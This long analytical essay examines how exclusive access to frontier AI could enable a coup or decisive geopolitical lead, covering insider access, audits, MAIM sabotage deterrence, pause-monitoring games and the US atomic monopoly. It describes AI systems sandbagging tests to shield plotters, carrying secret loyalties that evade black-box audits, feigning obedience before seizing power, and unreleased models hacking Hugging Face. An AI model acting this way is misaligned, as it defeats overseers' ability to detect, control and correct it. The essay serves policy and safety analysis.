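The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. It could help a small group even if no government or army had deployed advanced AI. The group might build weapons in automated factories or use AI advice to outmanoeuvre political opponents. If the army did have autonomous weapons, the group might hack them and take control. Weapons production would probably come last, since robots and factories take years to multiply. Political strategy needs no new hardware, so it could matter much sooner.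 A head of state who already has legal powers and a party would gain the most from it.

### How a few people get the best AI to themselves

Developers use a new model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In early June only selected partners could use it, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had just added another 150 organisations. Claude Fable 5, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats as the public counterpart of Mythos, came out in June or July. The public therefore waited roughly two or three months after the Mythos announcement for Fable 5, and Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos since before the announcement.

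Such a delay can be valuable to insiders. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has reason to praise OpenAI's product, but the claim fits METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

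The gap may have been larger by November. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold. In one public example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. This evidence doesn't show how many months ahead the internal models are.

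In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the delay before public release to grow. Patel argues that a release requires safeguards, legal work and extra training on tasks customers care about, which all take effort away from building the next model. Fear of a public or government backlash could also discourage releases. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from the best one.

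Companies need to keep customers and pay for chips, which discourages long delays, but Patel thinks this pressure will weaken if companies come to believe that reaching superintelligence first is worth far more than current sales.

Insiders can also run far more AI than outsiders, even when both have the same model. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, according to Liberty. That rate comes to over $200,000 a year, which few judges or journalists could afford. Executives who decide how a company uses its chips could allocate themselves vastly more than researchers use.

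Access could narrow within the company too. Forethought expects developers to keep the most dangerous abilities away from the public and most of their own employees, for good safety reasons. But a chief executive might demand an exemption to work faster, and a head of state might demand one on national security grounds. Once AI can do the research, most human researchers no longer need the best model for their jobs. A few people could then have access to much stronger AI than anyone else knows about, particularly if the AI deliberately does badly on tests to protect them.

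Some employees now want their companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If the companies did that, outsiders would lose access for as long as the policy lasted. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### A project leader's coup

Forethought uses a short fictional story to show how the three risk factors could combine. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him. He fears what the Pentagon will do with the technology, and a private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation of systems passes this loyalty on to the next.

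Outside testers find nothing, because the project's AI is much better than theirs. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that Reeves secretly controls. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Outsiders had their last good chance to stop this when Reeves began replacing the researchers. Until then, dozens of human teams knew what the project was training, and inspectors could have questioned them and read the data and code. Once the staff had gone and the hidden loyalty was in place, testing the finished systems came too late. The armed forces might have protected themselves by buying from a second supplier, but the government's merger had left no comparable one. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's good behaviour,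 and one might have worked even on the last day.

Reeves's action time is long, probably years, because the armed forces have to adopt a new generation of weapons. Reeves can wait that long because nobody knows there is anything to block, and no other project has AI good enough to find out. An official who used exclusive hacking tools during a crisis would need much less time, but might have to act openly from the first day.

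### Leaks, refusals and the army

A small group may not be able to keep such a secret, most obviously because insiders talk. More than two dozen people, not all of them employees, spoke to Mills about Anthropic's and OpenAI's most sensitive models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions company emails that reached the New York Times, which reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security.

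Leaks become much less likely as the number of people falls. If each participant in a plot has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, a plot with 150 participants has only a 5% chance of staying secret, but one with ten has an 82% chance. Davidson and his co-authors similarly reply that AI workers could replace the people who would otherwise refuse or report what they saw. That reply doesn't yet apply to the leading companies, where people still set research priorities and judge the results. A leak can also come too late. OpenAI's staff raised their concerns months before unreleased AI models hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the newspaper's report appeared only in late September.

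The AI might also refuse to help. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and they could train them to refuse to help with a coup. But this is an obstacle only if the plotters can't switch it off, and employees at AI companies can often use versions with few such restrictions. A chief executive could demand one. Many steps towards a coup, such as lobbying or looking for security flaws, also resemble ordinary work. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records of how people use AI over many sessions, and to build security that even senior executives can't get around.

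A worse problem for the plotters is that the AI may have its own aims. The Hugging Face hack shows that developers don't fully control their strongest models. Sensible plotters wouldn't rely on a system they knew was disobedient. But as Forethought points out, they might trust one that only pretended to be loyal, and their coup could succeed for a while before the AI took power from them.

Governments also have soldiers and police, and can arrest a chief executive or cut off a data centre's electricity. Forethought answers that a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when the rest of the military stayed out, and that AI might let a group hack military robots or secretly build its own. The objection still seems strong for a company executive in 2026, because there are few robots to hack and a private army would be easy to notice. It is much weaker for a president or a general, who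 already commands some of the forces that are supposed to stop a coup.

### Safeguards inside the organisation

Forethought proposes setting rules for what AI may do, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving outsiders enough knowledge and access to resist. Under the rules, AI would obey the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a project's security or give a model hidden loyalties. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. The armed forces would buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers would have to use AI from different developers so that one compromised model couldn't affect all their products.

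Audits are meant to find hidden loyalties before anyone important uses a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small test models with such loyalties for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* and found that audits from the outside mostly missed them, while checks of the training data caught them. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors see the data, the code and the model's internals. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining secure infrastructure, data checks, model checks and monitoring during use, but consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

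A company can also make tampering harder. Different teams can control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of them, and several people can review every change to the code. The company can store a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, so anyone can check whether the model has changed. These measures slow the work down, which gives an executive a respectable reason to remove them. Forethought hopes that safeguards will be harder to abandon if they are well established and add little burden. It also expects that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent most attempts.

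Sharing access involves a harder trade-off. The risk of a coup is very high when only one person has a dangerous capability, but giving it to everyone would also give it to terrorists. Forethought proposes giving several trusted groups access to the most sensitive systems, such as auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from all the main parties, and monitoring how each group uses them. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect critical systems. Giving nobody access is safe only if the restrictions hold, because the first person to get around them would have the capability alone.

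But each additional group gives foreign spies another place to steal from. A government worried mainly about theft may prefer one highly secure project, like the one in the Reeves story. Forethought accepts that centralisation could improve security and reduce racing, but advises against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government centralises anyway, Forethought wants courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

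Dividing control can also fail if the divisions are only formal. Armies have long split their forces between separate commands to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that the same approach works for AI only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, if a government's backup AI supplier, independent auditor and emergency off-switch all depend on one company's data centres, that company can disable all three.

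Two recent proposals would limit the lead itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a laboratory may use a newly trained model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the laboratory to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days of the waiting period. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public, it shouldn't trust that model to build the next one.

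Patel's rule would keep the models available to the public within about one generation of the models that build new ones. It would also give foreign developers more to distil, though Patel would allow released models to refuse advanced AI research. But the rule covers only building successors, so an executive could still use an unreleased model for political strategy or hacking, which is closer to what a plotter would want.

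### Laws and promises in December 2026

Existing rules mostly cover what developers release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main exceptions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to send the state a summary every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model, including to build or test other models. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal use.

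Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, which uses are off limits, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Those disclosures would have exposed Reeves at the right moment if they had been true and somebody had checked them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the law often regulates deployment but exempts research. A company could therefore avoid the rules by classifying its most important internal system as research.

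The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), an executive order of 2 June led to a framework under which a company can choose to have the government test an advanced model in the 30 days before its release. This testing could come months after a company starts using a model, and a model that the company never releases might not be tested at all.

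On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. It has no announced means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball describes Congress as deadlocked on AI legislation.

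In early December, the companies and the White House agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

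Outside auditors could make a plot harder to hide, especially if they had access to training data and could interview staff alone. But according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls they will check should monitor models' alignment and stop the models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", so a model that faithfully carried out a chief executive's secret orders could pass the check. The dated commitments don't limit who may use an unreleased model, and because they apply only to the companies, they don't restrain a president who asks for exclusive access.

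## How rivals detect and answer a leader's advance

Foreign rivals can corrupt an American laboratory's software, block its chip supply or bomb its data centres, though they can't audit it or take its chief executive to court. In the inequality *A* < min(*M*, *B*), these responses fall under *B*. They can close a window while the rival is still years from matching the leader's AI. A rival that expects a window may also act before it opens, so a lead could start a war before it gives anyone an advantage.

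### Why a rival might attack early

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained why states may fight anyway when power is shifting between them. The rising state can promise to honor a settlement after it becomes stronger, but nothing will force it to, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Theorists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if neither side misjudges the other's strength.

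Suppose two equally strong countries share a steady income over the next ten years. A war now would give each an even chance of taking all of it but would cost each a tenth of the total, so fighting is worth 40% of the total to either side. After the first year, one of them will have AI that lets it leave its rival with only 10% of the income from then on. Before then, the most the leader can offer the rival is all of the first year's income. Waiting would give the rival that 10% of the total plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%, so it does better by attacking now. It would wait if it could also count on keeping more than a third of the later income.

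Nuclear weapons make war less attractive, but a declining country might still start one. If war cost each country 35% of total income, attacking would be worth only 15% to the declining country, and it would accept 19% rather than fight. But if it expected to be left with nothing after the first year, waiting would be worth only 10%, and it would attack. Rivals therefore have less to lose by taking desperate risks when they expect a leader to dominate more completely.

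States don't always act on this logic. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. But some advocates of racing also worry about it. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects. By then, though, the United States would soon be strong enough to break the deal. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a way to make such a promise more binding. The United States would train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without this restriction. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much.

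Karl Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that mistaken fears of a disarming strike could also provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but a country gives that up if it thinks secrecy will help it win.

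### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed using this fear to keep the peace. The paper predicted that great powers would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival build superintelligence alone. It called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

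Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotaging a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it can work even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, since a developer that expects sabotage from any source has a reason to hold back. They also think the threat is realistic because frontier data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

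The proposal includes a ladder of responses, rising from hidden sabotage to open attacks on data centres and then on targets unrelated to AI. Small attacks at the start would give the leader a chance to back down. Delaney's version of the ladder also includes killing leading researchers and hiring local criminals to cut cables. The table shows some of the steps, with objections from Delaney and from *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

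| Response | Likely effect on the leader's project | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a training run | Loses some progress | Developers watch training closely and can restart from a saved copy |
| Destroy chips with malicious software | Slows the project | The chips differ and sit in many places, and operators can switch off the power |
| Fire missiles at data centres | Destroys some of the computing power | There are many targets, and everyone will know who attacked |
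| Explode nuclear weapons high above the country | Could set AI back by years | It damages electronics across the country and could start a nuclear war |

The best-known attack of the second kind was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's essay also describes war games in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped AI development in the games the writer saw. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it permanently.

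Delaying the leader could be enough to end its advantage, though a delay would be a poor result for someone who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. If a leader is three months ahead of a rival and the rival's sabotage delays it by six months, the leader ends up three months behind. If the leader's counterattack then delays the rival by six months too, the leader is three months ahead again and the rival has gained nothing.

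MIRI lists the conditions that deterrence has to meet. The dangerous activity must be impossible without crossing a line that the rival can describe and monitor. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The harm the leader expects from crossing the line must outweigh what it hopes to gain, and the leader must actually be weighing the two.

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM would work against the United States. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China will then launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. The first two estimates alone imply a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not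 the United States backs down.

### What outsiders can see

A rival has to notice an advance before it can respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are the easiest to count but may be poor guides to progress. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service and alarm Washington for no reason. A better algorithm might need no new hardware, so counting hardware could miss it. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, apparently because the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

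A software intelligence explosion is a serious problem for the theory that rivals can detect a leader's advance, because it would need no new chips and satellite images would show the same buildings as before. Public benchmarks don't help much either. In a text reposted by 53AI, Anthropic acknowledges that they can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies.

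Outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released. The November reports of much stronger unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI gave foreign governments a reason to investigate, but didn't show how capable the models were. A government with a spy in the laboratory may know much more.

Suppose a laboratory uses a new model for four months before releasing it, and a rival needs two months to organise a response. If the rival learns of the model only on its release, *B* is six months, and a plan that takes five months succeeds. If a spy reports the model after one month, *B* falls to three months and the plan fails. A leader's response to leaks may therefore matter as much as its technical lead, though greater secrecy may frighten rivals into acting on weaker evidence.

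Weak evidence can be very misleading when real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive advance. An intelligence agency would notice 80% of real cases and would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%.$$

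Seven in ten alarms would be false. Waiting for better evidence would prevent some mistaken attacks but leave less time to respond. AI Frontiers describes how this could get worse when each side knows about the other's dilemma. A leader that thinks its rival is about to attack may attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. To reduce the danger, they propose that governments talk regularly, inspect each other's data centres and verify where chips are. They also point out that intelligence agencies will spy on rival laboratories anyway. These are good reasons to want more openness, but they don't show that governments will achieve it. MIRI calls the plan circular because a state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

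Weak security also makes it easier for rivals both to watch a leader's work and to steal it. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work might advise American laboratories against the highest level of security, so that China could see what they were doing and sabotage them without missiles. But China's spies could also copy the model. That would shorten *M* as well as *B*, and a rival that could steal the leader's AI would have less reason to destroy it.

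### Red lines and escalation

A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but there is no equally clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* treats this as a basic difference from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation without human help.

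MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to react, and that a leader could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The second objection looks stronger now that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast, by METR's estimate, with people still directing the work. That speedup isn't a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, and the next might not be either, so a rival could watch progress speed up several times without finding an obvious moment to act.

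Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Small acts of sabotage could also show a leader that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for such warnings. Their critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. Escalating in several steps would be almost useless at that speed, because the leader could reach superintelligence before its rival took the second step.

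MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Rivals could monitor these much more easily and would have more time to respond. But the line would also block many useful AI systems, and governments would have to give those up long before they were sure of the danger.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If so, a threatened country may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can still push the leader towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. They add that a leader that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then consider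 stronger measures.

That reply is a partial concession to the objection. If destroying the project isn't enough to deter the leader, its rivals must threaten something worse, and MAIM begins to look like ordinary war. Rehman and colleagues also fear that a rival with poor intelligence might attack too soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protections that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it had lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

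The alternatives are meant to make rivals less afraid. Mueller's chapter considers three ways to avert an attack: protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival transparency or shared technology. Threats of retaliation are hard to make credible when nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient, which would also make a rival's first strike less rewarding. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These policies could reduce the temptation to attack, but mutual restraint would require each side to know whether the other was cheating.

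### How long an agreement could last

Gan's model of catch-up time includes a game that tests whether two rivals could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The leader has to discover any cheating and restart its own programme before the follower can catch up, and the follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause as both sides install more chips.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2, and the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Inspectors make an average of *m* discoveries a month, so the chance that they catch a cheater within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts and both get 1. Restarting is a believable threat because 1 is better than 0.6. A country therefore keeps the agreement if

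$$2.5 \ge (1-e^{-mw})\times 1 + e^{-mw}\times 3.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Each country gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, so neither will accept inspections that cost it more than that. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*, where *m* is the level of monitoring, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. Monitoring can be both sufficient and worth its cost only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

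| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Most that either country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.50 |

On these numbers, an agreement can hold through month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold through month 31.8. The game doesn't apply beyond that point, because a follower that started cheating later couldn't catch up before Gan's proposed 36-month pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. Gan's test case, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, includes a five-year pause.

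Monitoring counts as sufficient here if it makes cheating unattractive on average. At the start, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, so a country that cheated would succeed about two-thirds of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay. A government might not accept the cheaper standard if it believed that one successful breakout would end its independence.

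The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Small changes to them matter a great deal:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in an open race instead of half | 2.9 |
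| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan's main example also assumes that inspectors never report false findings, and that the leader would need 12 months of cheating to gain a decisive advantage, however many chips it had installed. If extra chips shortened that time too, the agreement would last only through month 12.4. The danger of AI can also weaken an agreement. In Gan's takeoff model, full-speed development by the leader carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the game includes the risks from that model, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1, after safety research had made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

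The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends. The cheating is therefore dangerous only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something decisive. A government that doubts a follower could do so would find Gan's agreement much easier to keep.

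The cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think those secrets are the main obstacle. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so an inspector looking for one would also see the other. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks. That could make arms control easier, but it wouldn't reveal a secret advance in a company's ordinary research.

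### A proposal to pace the laboratories

The leading American laboratories have begun to discuss limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

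*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit on AI capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

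Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A model might then become much better at hacking, one of the skills most likely to make a short lead dangerous, while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

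A good measure would still have to cover models that laboratories keep to themselves, because a company could otherwise submit a weaker model for testing and use a stronger one in secret. If the limit worked, followers could reach the leader's level while it waited for permission to continue. But each increase in the limit could create a new lead, because the first laboratory to prove its safeguards would be the first to move ahead. Chinese developers that had not joined could also use the wait to catch up.

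## Past leads: the atomic monopoly and the Spanish conquests

From 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. It neither attacked the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. Four centuries earlier, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions, starting with only a few hundred Spanish soldiers. People who argue about AI cite the monopoly as evidence that even a long lead can bring no lasting advantage, and the conquests as evidence that a small group can win with a modest lead.

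### How much the monopoly was worth

The United States began its monopoly with almost no bombs. The table compares the official count from the Department of Energy (1993) with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Total explosive power | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 kilotons | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 kilotons | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 kilotons | 32 |
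| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 kilotons | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 kilotons | 235 |

The two counts probably don't conflict. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded to a whole number. So from 1946 on, the official count is probably for the middle of each year and Gartner's for the end. Both overstate how ready the early stockpile was. In early 1947 it probably held the parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

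The bombs also had to reach their targets in propeller-driven bombers, which were slower than the new jet fighters. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the American war plans of these years, the first of which, Pincher, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. The planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe. According to the Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy an estimated 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but probably would not break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

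The monopoly lasted 49 months, but for the first three years the United States had too few bombs to carry out even this attack, and so too few to win a war. If it needed at least one bomb for each of the 70 cities, and its stockpile grew steadily from mid-1948 to mid-1949, it had enough by about the end of August 1948, a year before the Soviet test. Some bombers would have crashed or missed, so it could have carried out the attack for less than a year.

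### How long officials thought it would last

American officials also had to guess when the monopoly would end. The historian Michael Gordin collects their forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, nearly all of which gave too late a date for the first Soviet bomb.

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
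| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps late 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone and had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. He also thought little of Soviet engineers. According to Gordin, the obstacles Groves expected were real, and shortages of uranium and industrial capacity slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to build a nuclear industry whatever the hardship. Uranium also turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. The physicists came closer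 to the right date, but partly for the wrong reasons.

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project sent home a good deal of information about the American design. Groves knew more about this spying than other forecasters did, and apparently ignored it in his estimates. It is hard to say how much time the spies saved. They could help with the design, but not with the main causes of delay, which were a shortage of uranium and the need to rebuild factories.

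The United States had no agents on Soviet soil. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute in, but Soviet police immediately arrested almost all of them and shot them. Houghton contrasts this failure with the successful American effort to track Germany's atomic research during the war.

The forecasts were also vague. Many people said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1949. Some may have meant a first test and others a stockpile large enough for a war. Unreliable forecasts matter to anyone waiting for a better moment to act. In September 1948 the CIA's earliest date was about 21 months away, but the Soviet test came after 11 months. A president who planned an ultimatum for January 1950, when the United States would have many more bombs to back it up, would have issued it four months after the monopoly had ended.

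The United States still led in usable weapons after the Soviet test ended its monopoly, and by the middle of 1950 it had 299 bombs. According to Gordin, Soviet leaders kept the test secret partly because they feared an American attack before they had built more bombs, but President Truman announced it in September 1949.

### Who wanted to use it

The political scientist George Quester asked in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) why the United States had not used its monopoly to prevent others from getting the bomb. Kenneth Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, lists the people Quester counts as advocates of preventive war. They include Groves, Szilard, Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, several generals and, most surprisingly, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was famous for opposing the First World War.

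These people did not all want the same thing. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell described an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire, as "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) cites this letter when it counts him among those who wanted an immediate attack. In public, as Perkins (1994) shows in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, he proposed that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. From 1945 to 1947 he said the Soviets would probably give way.

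Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he still favoured the threat but did not expect the Russians to yield without war. Perkins finds no other statement by Russell that goes this far. Russell later denied having supported preventive war, but in 1959 he said on television that it was "entirely true" that he had. Both statements are defensible, because he had supported a conditional threat of war but not an unconditional attack.

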